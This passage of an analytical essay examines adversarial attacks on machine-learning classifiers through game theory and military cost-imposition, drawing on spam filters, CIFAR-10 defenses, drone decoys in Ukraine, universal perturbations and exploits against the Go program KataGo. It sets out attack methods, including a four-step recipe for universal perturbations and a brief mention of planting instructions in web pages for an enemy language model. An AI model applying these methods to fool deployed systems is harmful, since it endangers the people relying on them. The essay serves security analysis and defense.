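Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,893 messages, of which 481 were spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when nobody had altered them, and all 481 once the spammer could add words. The new filter missed 93. It blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

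These results are so good partly because the defender moves last. The spammer plans against the old filter, unaware that the defender has replaced it, and the defender knows the spammer's costs and options exactly. Dalvi and colleagues accept that neither side would know all this in practice, although they think each could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, also call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, but they give efficient methods an attacker could use to learn enough about a simple filter to defeat it.

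When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep taking turns in the game where the spammer adds words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Innocent-looking words became signs of spam once the spammer had used them heavily, so the spammer dropped them. They then looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to them.

### Committing first

A defender usually cannot count on moving last. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice and the follower sees it before responding. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) treats the spam filter as the leader and the spammer as the follower. Each side has its own objective, so the game need not be zero-sum. A spammer wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants.

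The defender chooses the filter's parameters $w$ to solve

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{D\in R(w)}\;\theta_{\text{def}}(w, D)$$

where $\theta_{\text{def}}$ is the defender's cost and $R(w)$ is the set of altered messages $D$ that suit the spammer best, given $w$. The formula resembles the one that Mądry and colleagues use for adversarial training. There, however, the attacker picks whatever hurts the defender most, while here the attacker picks whatever serves the attacker's own interests. Such nested problems are very hard to solve in general. Brückner and Scheffer solve a special case in which the attacker's costs are smooth and grow with the square of the change.

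They also explain that a defender can safely play a Nash equilibrium instead only if the attacker is rational and plays the same equilibrium, there is only one equilibrium, and the attacker knows nothing about the model before acting. Otherwise, the defender has no guarantee. An attacker who can probe the filter violates the last condition.

Brückner and Scheffer trained spam filters on small samples of old email from four collections and tested them on later email, at 80 points in time altogether. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a standard filter at 69 points and worse at 6. It beat a Stackelberg filter that assumed a worst-case attacker by 48 points to 9, but beat a filter that assumed both sides move at once by only 16 to 14. Modeling what the attacker wanted therefore seems to have helped much more than modeling who moved first. But the spammers were reacting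 to the filters in use at the time, so the test could not show how an attacker moving second would respond to the new ones.

### Does randomizing make image classifiers more robust?

In the spam models, the attacker can change words but incurs a penalty for doing so. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) consider attackers who can make any change within a perturbation budget. They treat the contest as zero-sum and impose a small penalty on the attacker, either for each input altered or for the size of the changes.

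They prove that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The best attack takes the inputs of one class that lie close to the classifier's boundary and moves them to the other side. This empties a strip along the boundary of that class, so the defender does best to relabel the strip, which moves the boundary and makes a different attack the best one. It follows that

$$\sup_{\phi}\inf_{h} R(h,\phi) \;<\; \inf_{h}\sup_{\phi} R(h,\phi)$$

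where $h$ is a classifier, $\phi$ an attack, and $R$ the error rate under attack minus the attacker's penalty. On the left the attacker commits first, and on the right the defender does. These correspond to the 0.2 and the 0.9 in the detector example. An attack that has to work against an unknown classifier is therefore always weaker than one designed for a known classifier.

Their second theorem shows that a mixture of two classifiers can have a lower worst-case $R$ than any single classifier, but it does not give the size of the reduction. The defender trains the second classifier to withstand the best attack on the first, then picks between the two at random. Since $R$ subtracts the attacker's penalty, part of the reduction may come from a higher penalty for the attacker rather than fewer errors.

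In their experiment on CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the improvement looked large. A mixture that used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network 20% of the time kept 55% accuracy under an adaptive version of PGD, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomize and drop the penalty. They prove that the order of moves then stops mattering:

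$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \;=\; \max_{Q}\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]$$

Here $\mu$ is the defender's mixture of classifiers and $Q$ is the distribution of inputs after the attack. A defender who announces the mixture in advance but hides each draw can match, or come arbitrarily close to matching, one who sees the attacker's distribution first. An approximate equilibrium always exists, and an exact one exists if the defender has finitely many classifiers. The theorem does not determine how low the error rate is at equilibrium. If one attack fools every classifier, the defender gains nothing by mixing them.

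The example that Meunier and colleagues use to motivate randomizing has a similar weakness. Randomizing helps in it only because the defender's list leaves out the best classifier. Half of the inputs belong to class −1 and sit at 0 on a line. The other half belong to class +1 and sit at −1 or +1 with equal probability. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. The defender's list has two classifiers, one for each side of the line. Each is wrong every time under attack, while an even mix of them is wrong 75% of the time. But a classifier that always answers "−1" is wrong only 50% of the time, whatever the attacker does. No mixture can beat that, because the attacker can move every input to 0.

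On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues found a gain of little more than one percentage point over ordinary adversarial training. Training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long as training one, and a mixture of four took twelve times as long.

Even these gains may come from weak tests. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that adaptive PGD, the attack Pinot and colleagues used, can greatly overstate the robustness of randomized mixtures. Using their own stronger attack, they found such mixtures more vulnerable than single adversarially trained networks. However, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives the conditions under which a mixture does help and offers a better way to train one.

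A defender may not need to keep drawing at random. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a majority vote over enough fixed random draws from a randomized classifier can perform almost as well under attack as the classifier itself. The vote also always gives the same answer for the same picture, which makes a system used for critical decisions easier to check.

### When both sides learn during the attack

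In all these models, each side chooses its whole strategy before play begins. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) lets both sides adjust as they interact. The attacker sees only the labels that a classifier returns, and sends up to 5,000 queries to find a way to alter an image so that it gets a chosen wrong label. The defender looks for queries that closely resemble earlier suspicious ones and answers them with the second most likely label. This misleads an attacker who is trying to find the boundary between two labels.

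Both sides learn by trial and error. The attacker adjusts its search and how it disguises its queries, and the defender adjusts how similar queries must be to count as suspicious. The team tested two attacks on CIFAR-10: BAGS, which searches at random, and HSJA, which estimates the direction of the boundary. An attack succeeded if the total length of the change was below 3, a looser limit than usual.

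| Attacker | Defender | BAGS succeeds | HSJA succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | No active defense | 5% | 100% |
| Learns | No active defense | 100% | 100% |
| Standard settings | Fixed rule | 0% | 7% |
| Learns | Fixed rule | 93% | 85% |
| Learns | Learned earlier, now fixed | 30% | 2% |
| Learned earlier, now fixed | Learns | 0% | 0% |
| Learns | Learns (best result for attacker) | 5% | 23% |
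| Learns | Learns (best result for defender) | 0% | 1% |

The side that adapts last usually does better. A fixed rule stopped nearly all standard attacks but failed against attackers who could learn. When the defender learned in response, it stopped those attackers too. The defense reduced accuracy on innocent queries by only about 0.3 points.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues see success rates level off over successive rounds and take this as a sign of equilibrium. That reading is uncertain because the last two rows show that the outcome depends on the training run. The researchers also acknowledge that simultaneous learning by both sides is not guaranteed to settle.

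The defense also works only against attackers who query the model. An enemy testing patterns on a captured drone might receive misleading answers, but could avoid them by extracting the weights. The defense does nothing against a pattern that a crew designed using another model.

### How well the premises fit a war

The detector example assumes that both sides know the payoffs. An army can test its detectors against its own patches, but it has to guess how well the enemy's will work. Suppose that attack 1 beats detector B with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. The even mix then lets the attacker succeed with probability 0.70, not 0.55. If the defender knew this, it would use detector A only 36% of the time and hold the attacker to about 0.65. The wrong guess therefore adds only about 0.05 to the attacker's chance of success, but no mix could have held it to 0.55. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers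 for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) includes uncertainty in its model and finds that the best defense still randomizes, over a simple family of classifiers. An army would still need some estimate of what the enemy might do.

Rationality matters less in a zero-sum game. With the original payoffs, the even mix holds the attacker to 0.55 on average, however irrationally the crew chooses, but the defender does not gain from the crew's mistakes. If crews used attack 1 out of habit, detector B would cut their success to 0.2, but a defender who always used B would be open to attack 2. Brückner and Scheffer warn that in games that are not zero-sum, a player who wrongly expects a rational opponent may do very badly.

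War is often not zero-sum, though these models require it to be. Paint costs the attacker money, but the defender doesn't gain the same amount. A drone that mistakenly strikes a civilian truck harms the defender but may not help the attacker. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) allows each side to have separate costs in a game where the attacker decides whether to attack and the defender chooses between two classifiers.

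These figures come from applying its formulas to the best CIFAR-10 models, assuming that attacks always fool the ordinary model and that both models cost the same to run. If an attack costs 40% of what a success is worth, the defender uses the ordinary model about 20% of the time, which lets just enough attacks succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker alters about 7% of the pictures, the share at which both models serve the defender equally well. If an attack costs less than about 25% of what a success is worth, the attacker always attacks.

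The premise of a fixed list of attacks fits adaptive attackers worst. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) puts known attacks and defenses into a table and computes the best mix with linear programming, a standard, fast method. The mix is optimal against the attacks in the table, but an adaptive attacker looks for one that is missing, like the third attack in the detector example. The theorem from Meunier and colleagues does not depend on a list because it covers every change within a given budget, but there is no agreed budget for a crew with paint and netting.

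Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a defense to stop their own adaptive version of the HSJA attack. Another adaptive version, called OARS, still succeeded against it 50% of the time. Retraining the defense against OARS cut this to 5%. A defender who can retrain may therefore regain most of the protection lost to a new attack, but the enemy can use the attack until then, and in war that delay may be long.

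## Cost imposition: when deception does not pay

A defender may counter a new exploit before the attacker gains enough from it to justify developing it. The cost claim depends on this possibility. Strategists call the general idea cost imposition and developed it to think about peacetime rivalry between states.

### Peacetime origins

Mahnken's *Cost-Imposing Strategies* (2014) is a general introduction to the subject. His *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers* (2017) contrasts cost imposition with denial. Denial tries to convince a rival that it cannot achieve its aim, while cost imposition tries to convince it that the aim would cost too much and that accommodation is the better choice. The robustness claim and the cost claim differ in much the same way, though the distinction is not sharp, because Mahnken also says that denial works by showing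 that an aggressor cannot succeed "at an acceptable cost".

*Small States Have Options Too* (2016) cites American stealth aircraft and the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defense program of the 1980s, as examples of cost imposition. Both were meant to burden the Soviet Union. It also includes attacks on the United States, such as intrusions into government networks, which led the country to keep adding layers of security that cost money and slowed people's work. It argues that a successful strategy imposes costs out of proportion to its own.

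It is hard to tell whether a strategy has passed that test. Ekman (2014), in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, re-examines a favorite success story, in which Britain built a new type of battleship, the Dreadnought, and forced Germany to compete from a position of weakness. But Britain had to retire 150 of its own ships, which its naval reforms had made obsolete, and the new ships cost up to 30% more than the previous class. At least one assessment found that the two countries devoted equivalent resources to the race.

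Ekman, a US Air Force colonel, also recalls comparing two fighter programs at the Pentagon. One was clearly more cost-effective, but a colleague defended the other because it would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman gave way because he did not understand what this meant.

### What the cost claim is not

"Cost imposition" often refers to a threat, in which a state warns that it will punish an enemy for attacking. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020), in *Persistent Engagement and Cost Imposition*, argue that such threats do not work in cyberspace short of war, because states there have strong reasons to keep acting. In their view, costs are a by-product of making an intruder's tools less useful. For example, US Cyber Command uses a public website to share malware it has found. Companies can then improve their defenses, and the malware's owner probably has to write a new version.

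The cost claim is closer to this practice than to a threat. A defender who trains every drone to recognize a paint pattern makes the pattern useless without warning anyone. In the continuing debate about cyberspace, Lawfare's *Cost Imposition Is the Point* objects that the approach Fischerkeller and Harknett favor lacks a clear account of how to impose costs. CSBA, an American defense think tank, uses "cost imposition" differently, for strikes and blockades that damage an enemy's economy.

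The cost claim also differs from the exchange ratio, which compares what the two sides spend. A $10,000 decoy that draws a $1 million missile has a ratio of 1 to 100. The cost claim compares what the attacker spends with what the attacker gains, so a deception with a poor exchange ratio can still be worth its cost if it saves something valuable.

A defense that makes an attack take a week longer imposes a cost only if the attacker loses something by waiting.

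Military writers have come close to applying the cost claim to recognition models. Air University's *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems* states the standard very clearly, but for satellites. If the US Space Force buys many cheap satellites instead of a few very expensive ones, an enemy who attacks them will spend far more than it gains.

*First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) discusses the deception of military AI and argues that nobody can remove all the weaknesses of machine learning and that the Pentagon should reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That standard concerns the defender's remaining risk, which can be low even if each deception is very profitable for the attacker. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a Marine Corps officer's thesis, urges the United States to invest in deceiving enemy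 algorithms, but it compares two kinds of attack by their strength, not by their financial return.

### The break-even condition

Deception pays when the average gain from using an exploit once is larger than the average cost:

$$pV > \frac{F}{N} + u$$

- $p$ is the chance that one use succeeds.
- $V$ is what the attacker gains from a success.
- $F$ is the cost of developing the exploit.
- $N$ is the reuse count, the number of times the attacker uses the exploit before the defender counters it.
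- $u$ is the cost of each use, such as paint and labor.

The attacker pays $F$ only once, so each use carries a smaller share of it as $N$ grows. Rearranged, the condition gives the number of uses needed to break even:

$$N > \frac{F}{pV-u}$$

In a notional case, a success is worth $100,000, the chance of success is 0.3, development costs $2 million and each use costs $500. Each use brings in $30,000 on average, or $29,500 after its own cost. Dividing $2 million by $29,500 gives 67.8, so the attacker breaks even at the 68th use. An attacker who has to stop after 67 uses loses $23,500 on average.

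The chance $p$ should include only the successes that the deception adds. If drones hit 20% of unpainted trucks on each trip and 10% of painted ones, then 90% of painted trucks get through, but 80% would have got through without paint, so the paint makes the difference on only one trip in ten. With $p$ = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the attacker needs 211 uses.

### What a defender can change

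The next table alters one number at a time in the notional case.

| Change | Uses needed to break even | How a defender might bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | |
| Development costs $4 million | 136 | Keep weights and training data secret |
| Chance of success falls to 0.15 | 138 | Use a more robust model or a second type of sensor |
| A success is worth $50,000 | 138 | Search the same road again, so that hidden trucks don't stay hidden |
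| Each use costs $1,000 | 69 | Force crews to repaint more often |
| Each use costs $10,000 | 100 | Make crews use expensive materials |
| Each use costs $30,000 or more | Never breaks even | |

Halving the chance of success helps the defender about as much as doubling the cost of development. Doubling the cost of each use barely helps, because $500 is small compared with the average gain of $30,000.

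The defender can also limit reuse without changing these numbers, by detecting the exploit and countering it before the 68th use. How quickly defenders do this in practice has to be judged from the history of countermeasures.

Raising the development cost cannot rule out a profit, because an attacker who can use the exploit often enough will still recover the money. To rule it out, the defender has to push $pV$ below $u$. In the notional case, that means reducing the chance of success to 0.5%, which is close to what the robustness claim requires.

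Failed attempts can also hurt the attacker. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticizes attack research for assuming that a failed query does the attacker no more harm than a successful one. In fraud or intrusion detection, a failed attempt may lead the operator to limit or block the sender's access, or to call in a person. Researchers have designed stealthier attacks that fail only a few hundred times, but that is still enough to alert a defender.

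A striped truck that fails to hide may likewise be easier to identify as hostile than a plain one. If each failure costs the attacker an extra $20,000, the 70% failure rate adds $14,000 to the average cost per use and raises break-even from 68 uses to 130. Tests on a captured drone don't incur this extra cost, because they alert nobody.

### Decoys and the weapons they draw

Decoys are the best-documented case, because journalists and armies have published prices for both the decoy and the weapon. An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks collects many of these prices. Its author fought at Pokrovsk in Ukraine and later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

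Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed decoy drones made of foam or wood into its air attacks on Ukraine. Each carries a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make it look like an armed drone to Ukraine's air defense. According to media reports cited in the article, decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks.

If we ignore development costs and use the price of the wasted weapon as $V$, the break-even chance of success is the decoy's price divided by the weapon's. The prices below come from the article, except $500,000, which represents a range from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

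| Decoy | Weapon it draws | What the decoy must do to recover its price |
|---|---|---|
| Foam or wooden drone, at most $10,000 | Western interceptor missile, $500,000 | Draw one missile in 2% of cases |
| Foam or wooden drone, at most $10,000 | Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone, $2,500 | Draw four interceptors |
| Inflatable armored vehicle, $10,000 | Javelin anti-tank missile, $216,717 | Draw one missile in 5% of cases |
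| Inflatable armored vehicle, $100,000 | Javelin anti-tank missile, $216,717 | Draw one missile in 46% of cases |
| Inflatable armored vehicle, $10,000 | Small attack drone, $400 | Draw 25 drones |

(The $400 drone price leaves out the explosive and any special sensor, so the last figure is somewhat too high.)

The first two rows show how cost imposition works. A Ukrainian crew with Sting drones may be no better at telling decoys from armed drones than a crew with missiles, but Russia gains less from each mistake the crew makes. Russia takes a net loss of $7,500 on each $10,000 decoy, even if every decoy draws an interceptor.

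This count leaves out the main reason for sending decoys along with armed drones, which is that an armed drone may get past while a crew is busy with a decoy. If an armed drone that gets through does $1 million of damage, the decoy need only raise that drone's chance of getting through by 0.75 percentage points to make up its $7,500 shortfall.

A decoy may also provide information about the enemy. The article describes the Spectr, a radar decoy from OM Defence Systems, as Ukraine's own long-range model, but Soha's *Drone mới đánh lừa radar, khiến mục tiêu 'phình to' 20 lần*, a Vietnamese report based on the website Defence Blog, describes it as a British prototype in trials with Ukrainian forces. The Spectr can make itself look up to 20 times larger on radar. An air-defense unit has to transmit to track it, and the signal may give away the unit's position.

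The price of a missile the defender wastes only roughly measures what the attacker gains. The gain may be far more than the price if the defender has few missiles left and cannot get more for months, or less if the defender has plenty.

Cheap attack drones make decoys harder to justify on the ground. The article suggests that a decoy meant to use up such drones should cost a fraction of $400. It proposes a simple radio transmitter with a few components that imitate a vehicle's heat, but identifies no documented use of anything that cheap. Keating, in *Hedge with Non-Kinetic Defense*, sees better prospects for decoys where the enemy's weapons are expensive. He wants the US Navy to store radar reflectors and inflatable decoys for a war with China, so that China would have to fire more missiles. An enemy who cannot tell one real aircraft from four inflatable ones must fire at all five to be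 sure of hitting the real one.

These prices are not evidence that decoys fool machine-learning models. The author calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result" and notes that armies have not automated every targeting system. He hypothesizes that a decoy works best when it is new to a classifier, before engineers retrain the model on confirmed examples, and that a decoy could waste the classifier's capacity even if the classifier eventually rejects it.

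### What the condition takes for granted

The condition describes when deception is profitable, but it determines whether an attacker will attempt it only if the attacker can estimate the numbers. Suppose an attacker expects each of 100 uses to have a 30% chance of success, for a total profit of $950,000, but the true chance is 10%. The attacker loses $1.05 million, so the defense meets the cost standard even though the deception succeeds about ten times.

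Once the attacker has paid for development, that money is gone, so using the exploit again makes sense as long as $pV$ exceeds $u$. In the notional case, even a 1% chance of success justifies another $500 of paint. High development costs therefore protect a defender mainly by discouraging attackers from starting, and an attacker who starts by mistake has no reason to stop early.

A defender might want to deter attackers by advertising how hard the model is to fool, but the details that would make this convincing could also help an attacker design an exploit. Mahnken describes the same choice for weapons in general, where a government can reveal a new capability to deter a rival or hide it to keep it effective in war.

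He also insists that a strategy must be aimed at a particular rival whose goals and weaknesses are known, and warns that states are bureaucracies whose habits can lead them to choose badly. An army might therefore keep paying for an exploit that loses money. *Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions* (2024) offers a method for estimating how much an opponent would have to spend over many years to remain as effective after a cost-imposing action. The method is designed for decisions about whole forces, and an estimate for one paint pattern would need much more detailed information about the enemy.

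Money may also be a poor measure of what the attacker wants. The War on the Rocks article counts a deception as profitable if the enemy spends more than the deceiver or if it gives the deceiver freedom of action. In January 2025, its author made a fake radio call from a command post, pretending to be in a trench that his side might already have lost. Two minutes later, a drone filmed Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker there to check. The call cost almost nothing and didn't make the enemy waste any ammunition, but it revealed who held the trench.

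In principle, $V$ can include such gains, but someone has to estimate their value, and the article's larger example shows how hard that is. In September 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove, and its commander called deception a key factor. The corps had also struck Russian drone crews and jammed their drones, so nobody can say how much deception contributed. Where a single success is extremely valuable, the condition may give little protection at any plausible cost.

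The attacker may have a cheaper way to deceive, so the condition has to hold for the cheapest method that works. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarizes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues that found no real attacker who computed gradients. If a crew spends $20,000 working out how to hang netting, and the netting saves a truck on one trip in ten, it breaks even on the third use. A defense that raises the price of optimized patches from $2 million to $20 million does not make the netting any less profitable.

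### What the defense costs the defender

A defense can make deception unprofitable and still be a bad purchase. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate a break-even like the earlier one for the RobustBench models, but assume that a robust model makes no more mistakes on attacked inputs than on others. If all mistakes are equally costly, it is worth using when

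$$z < aA$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the ordinary model, $a$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up. With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. It can afford to lose less than one percentage point.

If being deceived does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, however, the robust model can lose 8.7 points of accuracy, so 86.3% is enough. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference in harm can be very large, as when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. A missed vehicle that goes on to attack the defender's troops would be similar.

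Training adds to the cost. Raff and colleagues put ordinary training at up to $100,000 and say that a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. At those rates, a $100,000 model would cost $10 million or more. But the multiple varies greatly with the method. Training against a seven-step search takes about eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to pay for robustness and to look first for protection outside the model. This advice does not transfer directly to an army, which faces determined opponents more often than most companies do, but an army still has to compare the cost of robustness with the losses it expects to avoid.

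### Is extra work for the attacker a defense?

Many security researchers would not count a higher cost as robustness. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker artificially to a few thousand search steps. They would not call one defense more robust than another that fails equally often just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal", which a single working attack defeats. But it does consider incentives when describing real threats, and notes that someone who could fool a self-driving car may have little financial reason to do it.

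A defense can add very little to an attacker's costs. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested OARS, the adaptive method that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues later faced, against defenses that detect suspiciously similar queries. One attack on a CIFAR-10 model took about 900 queries without the defense and 1,500 with it. Commercial services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the defense added less than a dollar to the attacker's bill. The largest increase was about $18, for an attack on an ImageNet model that returned only labels. An informed attacker has no reason to use standard attacks, which would cost over $100 and usually fail.

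Adding $18 to a development cost of $2 million would not change the number of uses needed to break even, and neither would adding the cost of a few days on a graphics processor. Huang and colleagues' slower attack on CLIP took eight days, which would cost $576 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. If fooling a military model costs millions, most of the money must go to things other than computing, such as obtaining a copy of the model and testing designs outdoors.

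Defenses that slow the attacker's computation can burden the defender more than the attacker. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) proposes a defense designed to slow adaptive attacks. It cleans each image in 100 steps, so a defender using it on video at 30 frames per second would have to run 3,000 steps every second while the drone was flying. An attacker designing a reusable pattern has to do the slow calculation only once.

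The military reply is that a few days can decide a battle, even if that much computing time costs little. Mahnken counts lost time as a cost in its own right. The condition can account for lost time because a late exploit gets fewer uses. Suppose an offensive lasts ten days and crews can use a new pattern ten times a day. In the notional case, a pattern ready on the first morning gets 100 uses and earns $950,000. One that arrives three days late gets 70 uses and earns $65,000, and one that arrives four days late loses $230,000.

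This reply works only if the attacker cannot prepare in advance. An enemy who captured a drone in the spring can have the pattern ready before a summer offensive, so a week's extra computing would not matter. A defender could prevent this by holding back a new model until the fighting starts, provided attacks on the old model don't transfer to it.

The two standards agree more often than the dispute suggests. A defense that adds $18 to the cost of an attack fails both. They differ when the added cost is large compared with the expected gain. For example, if an enemy must capture a drone and spend months testing designs against it to save a few cheap trucks, the drone's model fails the robustness standard but meets the cost standard.

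## Reusing one exploit against many systems

An exploit that costs too much to save a few trucks can be a bargain if it saves a few hundred. Drones that run identical copies of a model have identical weaknesses, so an attacker who learns to fool one can fool them all. This is the main challenge to the cost claim. With enough uses, the development cost per use falls almost to zero, and the break-even condition reduces to

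$$pV > u$$

so deception pays whenever the average gain from one use exceeds the cost of that use, however expensive the exploit was to develop.

An attacker also breaks even sooner against a large fleet. In the notional case, where a success is worth $100,000, the attacker needs 68 uses to recover $2 million. That takes a week if painted trucks meet drones ten times a day, and less than a day if they meet drones 100 times a day. If the defender counters the pattern after three days, the attacker loses about $1.1 million at the lower rate and makes about $6.9 million at the higher rate.

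### Files and paint

A digital exploit is a file or a string of text, and copying it costs almost nothing. An attacker could, for example, plant the same instruction in thousands of web pages for an enemy's language model to read. A physical exploit needs paint, material and labor each time. With $2 million of development and $500 of paint per use, the average costs are:

| Number of uses | Digital exploit, cost per use | Physical exploit, cost per use |
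|---|---|---|
| 68 | $29,412 | $29,912 |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $700 |
| 1,000,000 | $2 | $502 |

Each use of a physical exploit costs at least $500, but that minimum provides very little protection. If paint has a 30% chance of hiding a truck, using it makes financial sense whenever hiding the truck is worth more than about $1,700.

The time it takes to paint trucks may matter more. If ten crews can each paint two trucks a day, 500 trucks take 25 days, and drones may film the first ones long before the crews finish. Hand-painted copies also differ and collect mud, so the chance of success can vary from truck to truck. By contrast, an attacker can copy a file exactly and release all the copies at once.

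### One pattern that works on most pictures

An exploit is reusable only if it works on scenes that the attacker did not design it for. Projected gradient descent normally computes a new change for every picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on most pictures when someone adds it to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns in four steps:

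1. Start with a blank pattern and a set of training pictures.
2. Add the pattern to a picture. If the label doesn't change, find the smallest extra change that would change it, and add that to the pattern.
3. If the pattern now exceeds the budget, cut it back. Then go on to the next picture.
4. Go through the set again until the pattern fools the desired share of pictures.

The experiment used a separate pattern for each of six networks. Each pattern was made from 10,000 training pictures and could change a pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. When added to 50,000 other ImageNet pictures, the patterns changed 78% to 94% of the labels the networks assigned, depending on the network. On one network, a pattern made from only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed more than 30%.

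Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the changes that fool a network on different pictures point in similar directions. In a test that limited the total length of the pattern added to each picture, a random pattern changed 10% of the labels, a random mixture of the 100 most common directions changed 38%, and a universal pattern, meaning a single pattern designed to work on many pictures, changed 85%. Each universal pattern also changed between 39% and 74% of the labels on the other five networks. Huang and colleagues later used the same idea against CLIP encoders.

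Retraining helped only a little. After the researchers retrained one network on ten patterns computed against it, a new pattern still changed 76% of the labels, down from 94%. The figure was 80% after a second round, and more rounds brought no improvement. Adversarial training against the worst change for each picture should protect better, since no single pattern within the same size limit can do more damage than those changes.

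These patterns have to cover the whole picture, so their closest physical equivalent is a patch like the one Thys and colleagues printed.

### A reusable way to beat a Go program

In the board game Go, researchers have followed one exploit through several rounds of attack and defense. Players take turns placing stones and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it. The new program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights.

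The first exploit against the Go program KataGo took only 20 days of computing on one graphics processor. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The exploit worked only when KataGo searched few or no moves ahead, and it lost all 1,000 test games after KataGo was given a simple rule against early passing.

The team then trained against the corrected program and found a much stronger exploit. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacking program won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful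 home computer. Amateurs can beat the attacking program, however, because it otherwise plays badly.

Developing this exploit took about 2,220 days of processor time, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, that is about $160,000. Reusing the exploit costs almost nothing. An expert player on the research team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people used it to beat four more Go programs.

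The attacking program did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it kept planning for KataGo's moves. A person who understood the exploit could adapt it. Using different models may stop an exact copy of an exploit, but not an enemy who understands why it works.

### Patching KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old exploit won none of 50 games against the new version. Wang and colleagues then trained their program for another 1,155 processor-days, about half the computing time the original exploit took. The retrained program won 47% of games at the superhuman setting, about half the original's win rate.

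*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses against newly trained attackers: KataGo's own training on ring positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defense, and a program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network.

| Defense | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
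| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Nine alternating rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the first row was new and led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The others all used rings again, in slightly different shapes that a person can handle as easily as the original. The alternating rounds did make some attacks harder. The attacker in the third row won 81% of its games, but only 4% when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move.

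Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computation an attacker needs, which is close to what the cost claim is about, and their results are mixed. The attackers in the third and fourth rows needed at most 26% of the computation that had gone into the program they beat. But during the alternating rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. A defender can therefore patch a known exploit with relatively little computation, but the attacker may be able to use each new one before the patch is ready.

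A later design has not been tested as hard. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines a transformer with a conventional network. On the paper's measure, the ring attack's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. However, the researchers used 24 recorded games and did not train a new attacker against their program.

Go suits this kind of attack unusually well, because anyone can download KataGo and play against it as often as their computing budget allows. An enemy who tests painted trucks in front of a captured drone learns much more slowly. If the enemy extracted the model and simulated the scenes accurately enough, most of that difference would disappear.

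### AI agents that develop attacks

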